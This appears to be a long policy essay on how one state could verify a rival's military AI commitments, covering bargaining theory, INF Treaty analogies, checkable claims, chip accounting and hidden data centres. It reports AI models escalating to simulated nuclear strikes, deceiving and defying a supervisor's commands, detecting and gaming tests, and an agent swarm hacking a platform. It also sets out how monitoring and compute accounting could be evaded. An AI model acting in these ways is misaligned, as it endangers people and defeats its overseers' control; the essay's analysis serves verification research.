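# Inspecting a rival's AI systems to verify its intentions and commitments

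## What a state would want to learn from a rival's AI systems

Verification is any process one state uses to assess whether another keeps to an agreed rule or claim. In arms control it has mostly meant measuring objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for instance, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. States are now bringing AI into defence, intelligence and diplomacy. A rival might reasonably want to examine those systems, both to check promises about them and to learn about the government that uses them.

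No state is publicly known to inspect a rival's AI models as of late 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced plans for a line to report incidents, but no formal AI agreement. The inspection that does exist is domestic. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

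The case has to be hypothetical. State B has 20,000 declared AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large models. It has promised its rival, State A, that its AI systems will not prepare or launch a surprise attack, and that a person will make every decision to use force. State A, the inspecting state, checks this claim. If it could believe the promise, it could keep fewer forces on alert. State B, the inspected state, tries to prove the claim and would benefit from a calmer rival.

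### What an AI advisor or agent consists of

Each of State B's systems is built around a model. The model's weights are numbers learned in training that, with the running code, determine how it responds. The owner also gives the model instructions, in the form of text and settings, when putting it to use. A defence ministry's instructions might describe its doctrine, list the officers entitled to give orders and rule out certain requests. The ministry can rewrite these instructions at any time without changing the weights.

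The system also has tools, meaning the other software and equipment it can operate, such as a database of satellite images, a messaging account or the controls of a drone. It has some degree of authority, which is what it may do with those tools without a person agreeing first. Tools and authority distinguish an AI advisor, which analyses and recommends while people decide, from an AI agent, which takes actions itself. The same weights can serve in both roles, so an inspector who had only the weights could not tell which one State B had built.

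In practice the two roles can be hard to tell apart. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) to soldiers. The US military's strategy for joining up its command systems has three pillars, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to the second, where it sorts and analyses incoming information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also covers nuclear command and communications. State B could keep the letter of its promise by giving an officer a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, because the officer would formally make the decision.

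A disposition is how a model tends to act across situations, including ones it has not yet met. Unlike an instruction, it can exist without anyone having written it down or even intended it. Suppose State B's instructions forbid its planning system to draft a first strike, but a general asks the system for an "exercise" that would move fuel, bridging equipment and ammunition to the border overnight. An inspector who has read the instruction cannot tell from it alone whether the system would decline, comply, or comply and warn someone, because that depends on the system's disposition.

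Two sets of experiments that Fujimoto and Benz summarise show why the difference matters. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five off-the-shelf models in charge of simulated countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Every model showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models chose violent or nuclear ones in rare cases. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found cases of unprompted deception and of simulated nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's commands, which stronger reasoning did not eliminate.

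These rates come from war games played by models that are now several generations old, so they don't predict how a ministry's system would behave in 2026. The possibility of such a gap is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the incident among the reasons for louder calls for independent testing.

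### Why rivals miss deals that would spare them a war

Whether any of this could make State B's promise believable depends on why rivals disbelieve each other. Political scientists often start from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The puzzle is why two states end up fighting when war is costly and both would have done better to agree on the same outcome in advance.

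In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than war.

More generally, let the stake be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that State A wins a war, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to State A and State B, measured on the same scale. War is worth *p* − *a* to State A, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to State B, so it prefers peace as long as State A's share is below *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer a bargain to war if it gives State A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting. The result requires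 that the stake is divisible and that neither state is risk-seeking.

To explain a war between rational states, then, one has to explain what kept them from a bargain in that range. Fearon found two convincing answers. (He considered a third, that some stakes cannot be divided, and thought it weaker; Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems.)

One reason rivals fail to agree is that each knows things about itself that it has reason to hide or misstate. This is the private information problem. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. With those odds in the $100 game, Russia would hold out for about $80 and Japan for $30, a total of $10 more than there is to divide. Japan was better informed because it had good intelligence on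 Russian forces and knew more about its own reformed and largely untested army. But it could not use that knowledge to bargain. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. This last difficulty, the transparency-security trade-off, also applies to AI inspection, because what proves a state's compliance to a rival may also expose secrets and make the state less safe.

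The other answer is the commitment problem. Rivals fail to agree because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal, and both know it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they feared he would use the islands as leverage for further demands. War followed, though on Fearon's reading both sides clearly wished to avoid it. He stresses that commitment problems do not depend on misunderstanding. Two governments can understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to reach a deal, because the deal itself would create the temptation to break it.

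State B's promise has both problems. Because making it requires no sacrifice, State B would make it just as readily if it were planning an attack. Fearon proves a version of this for threats. If State A softened its demands whenever State B sounded resolute, State B would sound resolute whether or not it was willing to fight, so State A would learn nothing and press the same demand. Even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what State B will want once its position has improved.

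### What inspectors can do with a model that they cannot do with a leader

In July 1914 the German government needed to know whether Russia would fight if Austria moved against Serbia. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures. The warning made little difference in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The minister may have meant it, but the German government had no way to check.

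Inspectors can partly examine an AI model's intentions directly, which has never been possible with a cabinet. If they hold a copy of the weights and the running code, they can restart the system as often as they like and put it through the same crisis a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, such as a longer deadline, a different ally, or an order from a colonel rather than a minister. The copy retains nothing between runs unless someone gives it a memory, whereas a foreign minister would see through the exercise by the second interview. Inspectors can also use interpretability methods to study the model's internal workings as it runs.

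The value of such inspections is disputed. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the neutron detector gave a physical reading that trained experts on either side could check against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. In their judgement, interpretability is not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept. Behavioural tests are also limited, because a capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. The Indian Express notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document without legal force, already lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks.

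Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* goes further and treats AI as a source of the information problem. It is about conflict between AI systems and people, but two of its reasons also apply to conflict between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AI systems are hard to interpret. If State B's own engineers are unsure how well its planning system would perform in a real campaign, State A will be even less sure, and the two governments are more likely to disagree in the way Russia and Japan did. On this view, inspecting the model would mostly reduce uncertainty that the model itself had created. That seems about right for military capability, but less clearly so for intentions, because rivals had almost nothing to examine before AI.

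Some models are already open to anyone. Chinese companies have typically published their models' weights, although the government is moving to keep the most capable models closed, as MacCarthy (2026) explains in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. State A could download and test a published model without asking permission, but it would learn much less about the system in State B's defence ministry, which may have had further training and will have its own instructions, tools and authority.

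### The system, its owner now, and its owner later

An inspection might tell State A what State B's AI system will do, what State B's government wants now, or what that government will do in future. State A could easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the next, but the evidence gets weaker at each step.

What the system will do is the easiest question to answer, because inspectors can examine the system itself. The answer would matter even if State B were honest. Its leaders might want peace and still rely on an advisor that inflates every threat, or on an agent that escalates when communications fail. Fearon's private information is something a government knows and hides, but State B may not know how its own system behaves in a crisis. If so, it has a selfish reason to want the tests done, which inspected states do not usually have.

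The disposition of State B's AI system can differ from the intentions of State B's government. A peaceful government may own a dangerous system, as just described, and a government intent on attack may own a system that passes every test because its general staff is planning the attack without using the system. A third case, perhaps the most likely, is a model that does whatever its user tells it to do, which is compatible with any intention the government might have.

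Inspectors could still learn something about State B's aims, but they would learn more from finding a suspicious model than from finding none. If they found that State B had trained a model specifically to conceal troop movements from State A's satellites, they would have good reason for alarm, since someone had to choose that goal and pay for the work. State B might reply that its defenders need to rehearse against such concealment, and this could be true. Finding no such model should reassure State A only slightly, because states launched surprise attacks long before AI existed.

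Inspectors are least able to learn what State B will do later. After they leave, the ministry can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, replace it, or switch it off and hand the job to officers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats the ability to understand other parties and the ability to make commitments as separate requirements for cooperation. In one of its examples, governments understand one another well enough to agree to share medical supplies in a future pandemic, but come under great pressure to renege when the crisis arrives. Similarly, State B's ministers could be sincere this year and change their minds in two years because a quick victory had become possible. Inspectors could not have found that decision in the model's weights, even if they had read every one correctly, because nobody had made it yet.

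## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

No inspector could check State B's promise as it stands, because it is about what State B means to do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that states can verify an agreement only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that the other side could at least in theory obtain. A rule about where certain objects are located meets this condition, but a declaration of intent does not, so the study leaves out agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions.

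Before anyone visits a data centre, the two states therefore have to rewrite the promise as narrower claims, each of which some observation could show to be false.

### What the neutron detector measured

The INF Treaty's neutron detector was used to check an ideal claim of this kind. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some bases for the banned SS-20 into bases for the permitted SS-25, an intercontinental missile that travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher. American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. They argued that the missiles could be told apart by their nuclear warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one. Three warheads emit a different pattern of fast neutrons from one, and the difference can be detected from outside a closed canister.

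Inspectors needed benchmarks to compare their readings with. In the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. On later visits, which lasted no more than 24 hours, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for the Soviet side to open, whatever its reading.

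A signature here is a measurable property that differs between forbidden and permitted objects. The two governments had a sample of each missile, agreed in advance how large a difference would count, and could settle a doubtful case by looking inside. Some violations also have unavoidable by-products. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the example of flight tests. A state that wanted to maintain or improve the banned missiles would have had to test them at the banned ranges, and its rival could detect the launches.

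A model's intent has no signature like this. State A has no benchmark for comparison, because even if it trained its own model to plan surprise attacks and studied its internal workings, it couldn't be sure that a dangerous model built by State B would look similar. The same computation can also serve opposite purposes. Harack and colleagues mention the search for weaknesses in software, where a security tester and a criminal might send a model the same request and get the same answer, with only the context to distinguish them. A timetable for moving fuel to the border could likewise be part of a defensive exercise or an invasion.

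Computation is also hard to observe. In a summary of the study, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector without special tools learns essentially nothing about what a computer in the same room is computing. Even with the right tools, State A's inspectors might read the whole timetable and still not know what it was for.

Nobody asked nuclear inspectors to measure intent either, and they rarely measured warheads. A 1989 Sandia conference paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, describes neutron readings as the INF Treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) finds the same pattern in later treaties, which focused on missiles and other delivery systems because these are relatively easy to observe. Negotiators chose objects that could stand in for what they feared. State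 A has to do the same, by looking for facts about State B's AI systems that it can observe and that State B would have to change in order to attack.

### Seven claims in place of one promise

The two states might settle on these claims:

| What State B claims | Evidence that would count | What would falsify the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It has declared every military AI system and all the chips they run on | Chip counts at each site, and computing records that add up | An undeclared site, or computing that no declared system explains |
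| Each model came from the declared data and code | Records of the training run that inspectors can partly repeat | A repeated stretch of training that produces different weights |
| The planning system's instructions forbid it to draft a first strike | The full text and settings, copied from the running system | Different text on the working machines, or a second version for certain users |
| The planning system refuses such requests even when a user disguises them | Refusals across many varied test crises | More failures than the two states agreed to tolerate |
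| The model that inspectors tested is the one in use | Matching fingerprints (short codes computed from the weights) on the test machine and the working machines | A mismatch, or answers that the tested model would not give |
| No AI system can release a weapon without a person's command | A trace of every possible firing command back to a person | Any route by which software could issue the command itself |
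| All of this stays true after the inspectors leave | Repeat visits, monitoring, and notice of every change | A change that State B did not announce |

Researchers have worked out the claim about training in the most detail. Harack and colleagues describe a training plan, which lists the data, algorithms, settings and starting weights. Anyone with the plan could reproduce the model, apart from small differences caused by hardware noise. A proof of training is evidence that a given model came from the declared process. It covers only the model's origin, and the study points out that a model trained on unobjectionable data might still acquire dangerous capabilities.

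Instructions are text, so inspectors can read them and compare them exactly. Dispositions are harder to check because inspectors can only test a sample of the system's behavior. No number of refusals could prove that State B's planning system *never* helps with a disguised attack plan, though a single failure would disprove it. A more realistic claim is that the system rarely fails. If it refused in all of 1,000 independent test crises, State A could be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.3 percent. This assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the requests State B's officers would make, which neither side can guarantee.

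An earlier report, Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to check the claim about firing commands without inspecting all of a drone's software. The common view was that inspectors would need all of it to rule out a hidden program controlling the weapons, which no military would allow. Mittelsteadt instead divides the drone into subsystems. The state opens only the few that matter, such as the one that releases the weapon, which Mittelsteadt calls "verification zones". The rest, including the operating system, stays closed, and inspectors assume that AI controls it. They then work out where a firing command could come from. The claim stands if the command could come only from the open part and inspectors can trace it to a person, and fails if it could come from the closed part.

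This framing is attractive because inspectors would look for a connection in the wiring or code without having to judge what the model is like. But it requires State B to show a rival the firing controls of its drones.

For the last claim, that nothing has changed, Mittelsteadt suggested recording a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the code. A mismatch shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, and State B will have good reasons to update its software often. Mittelsteadt also borrowed a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who held that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A hidden missile force takes a long time to build, so occasional visits might catch it,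 but State B could load new instructions in seconds. Monthly visits could therefore be frequent enough to check the claim about training but nearly useless for checking the claim about instructions.

### Why "will not" is harder to show than "does"

Most of State B's claims are at least partly negative. It says that it has no other systems, no second set of instructions, and no weapon that fires without a person. Such claims carry a heavier burden of proof, as Harack and colleagues explain. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it in front of its rival, but to show that it lacks one, it has to account for every place where the capability might be. State B might convincingly account for what one team of engineers does all day, but it would struggle to show that there is no second team.

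A negative claim about a single object is much easier to check. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* describes how inspectors under New START, a later nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, reused the INF detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. The inspectors had the object in front of them, and the detector covered all of it. AI inspectors come closest to this when a claim is about a particular file or machine, for example that one model's instructions contain no exception for the general staff.

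State A can partly check wider negative claims. Harack and colleagues recommend starting from declarations, which give inspectors a limited number of definite statements to check. State A can meanwhile use satellites and intelligence services to look for what the declarations leave out. State B's supply of chips also limits how much undeclared work it can do. If State B accounts for the work of 19,000 of its 20,000 chips, at most 1,000 are free for anything else, unless it has chips that State A doesn't know about.

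How much this should reassure State A depends on what 1,000 chips can do. When the Oxford study appeared, training the largest models took tens of thousands of chips. But a user can modify an existing model and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware, so a hidden planning cell might need only a copy of a model and a few dozen of the missing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that proposes six layers of verification, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That includes training a new frontier model, but a planning cell would be far too small. Accounting for chips can therefore provide much better evidence that State B is not secretly building a powerful new model than that it is not secretly using one.

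### What the Oxford study expects states to be able to verify

Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, so that any scheme that survives them should also work in easier conditions. They assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot watch only the big ones. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. Finally, they assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to govern this work in detail, so verification has to be compatible with secrecy. They are less pessimistic about politics. Their forecasts for five years ahead assume serious effort throughout, and the five years begin only when states start making that effort.

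The study sorts possible agreements into five families. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. They could also verify transfers of knowledge and transfers of resources such as chips, as long as the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable. A fourth family covers preparation for emergencies, including systems that would detect dangerous computations and respond to them. States could not verify these agreements today but might be able to after five years.

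State B's promise belongs to the fifth family, regulation. According to the study, states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but they could after five years. The prospects for verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons are "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

AI in a data centre is easier to verify than AI in a weapon, largely because of where the chips are. A data centre stays in one place, and visiting inspectors would see little beyond the building's layout and the equipment they came to check. Engineers can attach monitoring hardware to its network, and a neutral data centre that both states trust could run the checks on secret material. The remaining obstacles are mostly secrecy and scale, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that some recent Nvidia chips already allow limited verification of less sensitive work. A weapon moves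 around, and its owner doesn't want a rival to know where it is. Inspectors would also need to see software that is part of what makes the weapon effective.

State B's promise covers systems on both sides of this line. Its planning system runs in a data centre, so the claims about that system may become possible to check. Its drones are mobile weapons, and the pledge that a person takes every decision to use force matters most for them. Mittelsteadt's verification zones offer a technical way to check that pledge, but Mittelsteadt presented them as possibilities for engineers to develop further. Nothing in the Oxford study suggests that the political obstacle has shrunk since 2021.

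Even in data centres, checking how State B uses a model would be harder than checking how State B trained it. Harack and colleagues give several reasons. People use models in many settings, and records of use are more sensitive than records of training. Most ways of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer are far slower than producing the answer. And a very small amount of use can be dangerous, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of it. Drafting one attack plan might take minutes of computing, compared with months for training a model.

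### When State B keeps every rule and State A is no safer

State B might pass on all seven claims, but Baker and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set mark on a risk test. That would not show whether either limit addresses the original worry, a question the RAND paper leaves to other work.

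The warning applies to State B. An officer there could get an attack plan without asking the system for one, by requesting a fuel schedule on Monday, a survey of bridges on Tuesday and a study of State A's radar coverage on Wednesday, then combining the results by hand. Each request has an innocent use, so the system could fulfill all three and still have a perfect record of refusing attack plans.

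Nuclear treaties had this gap too. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not cover non-strategic nuclear weapons, so a state could add to those without breaking the treaty. The treaty was still useful because it also capped delivery systems, and a warhead can't reach its target without a missile or an aircraft. Rules about AI are seldom tied so closely to the danger. A limit on computing power may constrain little a few years later if better algorithms achieve the same result with less, so Harack and colleagues want any such threshold to be open to rapid revision.

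State A's negotiators could test each draft rule by asking how State B would attack while obeying it, and how much the rule would delay the attack. If State B's officers had to assemble the plan by hand and needed three more weeks, State A would have three more weeks to notice and could keep fewer forces on alert. If the rule would not delay State B at all, State A should offer nothing in return for it, however well the inspectors could verify it.

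## Accounting for computers and finding undeclared systems

State B's first claim is that it has declared all its military AI systems and all the chips they run on. Inspectors could not check this by looking for models, because a model is just a file. Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, less than half the capacity of a drive that costs about $90. An officer could copy them without changing the original and carry the drive out in a pocket.

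Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file, and a large number of chips needs a building, a power supply and cooling. Baker and colleagues compare chips with the other inputs to AI development. Data and algorithms take almost no space. Electricity comes from large, visible plants, but it has so many other uses that inspectors would have to examine the whole economy to account for it. High-end AI chips, by contrast, are bulky, and few people outside AI need them in large numbers.

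Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore recommends tracking chips through this supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

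The simplest way to track State B's chips is to send inspectors, who could start almost immediately. They could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes how servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a capable state that extracted the key could send the reply from another machine.

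Counting chips can be very precise. Suppose State B has moved 1,000 of its 20,000 chips to a secret site. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 48 chips are missing, they would have to ask for about 1,200 to have the same chance, which is tedious but possible. This assumes that State B can't pass off another chip as a missing one by relabeling it, so Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to forge.

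Nuclear inspectors already do similar accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency gets an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility and calculates whether any has gone missing (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec rates an equivalent list of AI hardware as hardly feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand one. Two states could give each other that power in a treaty. Even then, computing would be harder to account for than plutonium, which is still there to weigh at the next visit. An hour of computing leaves behind only its results and whatever records the operator kept, so State A has to collect evidence while the chips are working.

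### What State A would have to establish

Baker and colleagues break the task into two parts. State A has to verify that State B's declared uses of computing are what State B says they are and comply with the rules. It also has to verify that State B has no undeclared uses.

Suppose State B declares that it used 12,000 chips throughout the spring to train a model to plan supply routes. The declaration could be false because State B used the chips to train something else. It could also be true and still describe a violation, for example if the training data included plans for a first strike. State B could also run undeclared work in a data centre that inspectors already visit, or in one they don't know about.

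A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would therefore add little if State B could easily build a hidden one. State B could also split a violation between declared and hidden data centres, keeping each part small enough to escape notice. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each part at, say, half the overall limit.

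Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. This is understandable, since it is easier to design equipment for a building that inspectors can enter, but it leaves State B's most promising route the least studied.

### Three ways to monitor a working chip

Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). The other three rely on equipment.

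The most direct method uses security features inside the chip. One of these, secure boot, is meant to let the chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a record of each job, including the code, the data and the resulting model, and sign it with a key stored in the chip. The chip could also count its records, so that State B couldn't delete one unnoticed.

This would show State A more than any other method, but it requires chips that can withstand attack by their owner. Existing security hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing State B's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues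 use for an Nvidia H100. The two states would also need a manufacturer they both trusted.

Network taps are separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare this traffic with what the declared work should produce, so State B would have to leave it unencrypted or share the keys. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but these connections carry terabytes of data a second and are often proprietary, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap but reveal less. At either point, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that a group of chips ran the declared job and nothing else.

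Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They can be as simple as an electricity meter on each server, and inspectors could add them to existing equipment. A meter shows roughly how heavily the chips were used, but not for what. Inspectors would need to seal the sensors against tampering, look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and analyse the readings on secure computers that both states trust. They would also need much better estimates of how much power a given computing job should use.

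State B has its own reason to distrust taps and sensors, because a device that State A installs in a military data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, published design and that State B take apart a random sample of the devices.

They found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified, but they judge that State B could probably get around all three kinds of equipment until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024. Most of the verification methods they examined needed years of development, though they argue that closer physical access, such as letting inspectors stand beside the servers, can often make up for immature technology.

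Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two small prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, where a verifier would re-run some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and will publish failures as well as successes. This is the builders' own account of work in progress, and it does not report results. State B's chips would fill several hundred racks, and its engineers would have far more time and money than a test team to find a weakness.

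### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting means checking that declared computing work adds up to what the known chips could have done. Suppose each of State B's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so State A assumes that they achieve 40 percent of this on average, a figure known as utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they could perform

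20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

State B declares work that required 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The difference is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the total, which 3,900 chips could perform by running for the whole period.

If State A's estimate could be wrong by 10 percent either way, the true total lies between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the lowest figure is well above what State B declared, so State A would detect the gap. But suppose State B had declared everything except one secret training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run would be about 5 percent of the total, so State A could not distinguish it from measurement error. State B could finish the run by using all its chips for just over four days, or about 1,000 of them for the full 90 days. It could also save the partly trained model and continue in the next period.

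Whether a run of that size matters depends on what the two states want to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in several proposed agreements. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and the secret run used three times that many. Others would allow up to 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

A gap would not prove that State B had cheated, either, because large groups of chips often break down. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. State A would first have to ask for an explanation. If it wasn't satisfied, Baker and colleagues suggest a closer investigation of the suspicious site, then more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases a demand that State B switch the chips off until the question is settled.

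An error of 10 percent may also be optimistic, because utilisation is hard to estimate. It ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work and the equipment. If State B's engineers secretly achieved 50 percent, their chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and State A's calculation would miss 1.6 × 10²⁵ of them. State A could protect itself by assuming 50 percent from the start, but then an honest State B that achieved only 40 percent would appear to be hiding a fifth of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the inspecting state help the other side run its chips more efficiently. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, and State A seems very unlikely to do it for a rival's defence ministry.

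State A could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of work, the precision of the numbers and the temperature. Chips also often repeat calculations during training, because this can be faster than fetching the earlier result from memory. State B could claim that its chips had repeated more calculations than they had, and use the spare operations for something else. The two states could ban repetition, but that would make all of State B's training less efficient.

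State A could also compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. It could find the expected pattern by running the same work on similar chips. Baker and colleagues leave open whether State B could finish a job in less chip time without changing its power pattern, which would free chips for secret work.

State B could avoid some of these calculations by making its chips unsuitable for large training runs. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which takes far more data than sending out finished answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a model to answer questions efficiently, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. State A would need physical access to check the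 cables but wouldn't have to see any code. It would not learn from this method what State B's officers were asking the planning system to do.

### Looking for chips that State B did not declare

All of this covers only the chips State B has declared. State A can look for undeclared chips by tracking chip sales or by searching for buildings that might house them.

Sales records leave many chips unaccounted for. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could reduce the untraced number to around a million. State B's declared stock is a tenth of one percent of the world total, so it could own a second stock of the same size without noticeably changing these figures. If governments tracked every new chip from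 the factory, the untraced number would at least stop growing, and at the start of the agreement State A would mainly have to search for older chips.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and it typically has cooling towers or big water chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with air conditioning like that of many commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

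Electricity use has a similar limit. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. State A would also need records from State B's power companies, which State B could falsify.

These methods work less well if State B tries to hide the site, for example underground or inside what looks like a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

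An undeclared data center might even be under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 chips on the seabed. Cables could deliver the necessary 150 to 200 megawatts, and seawater would cool the chips. Satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need people to reseat connectors and replace failed links, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. State B could install many spare connections, but that would be very expensive and cause long delays. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs, and their operators broadcast the ships' positions.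 Teague and colleagues therefore think a hidden site on land is more likely.

### Scattered chips and better algorithms

State B could spread its secret chips across several sites. Training runs normally need chips close together because they exchange so much data. Sending one copy of Llama 3.1-405B's weights over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take 18 hours. Newer training methods reduce the data sent between sites by letting each site work alone for long stretches before combining its results with the others.

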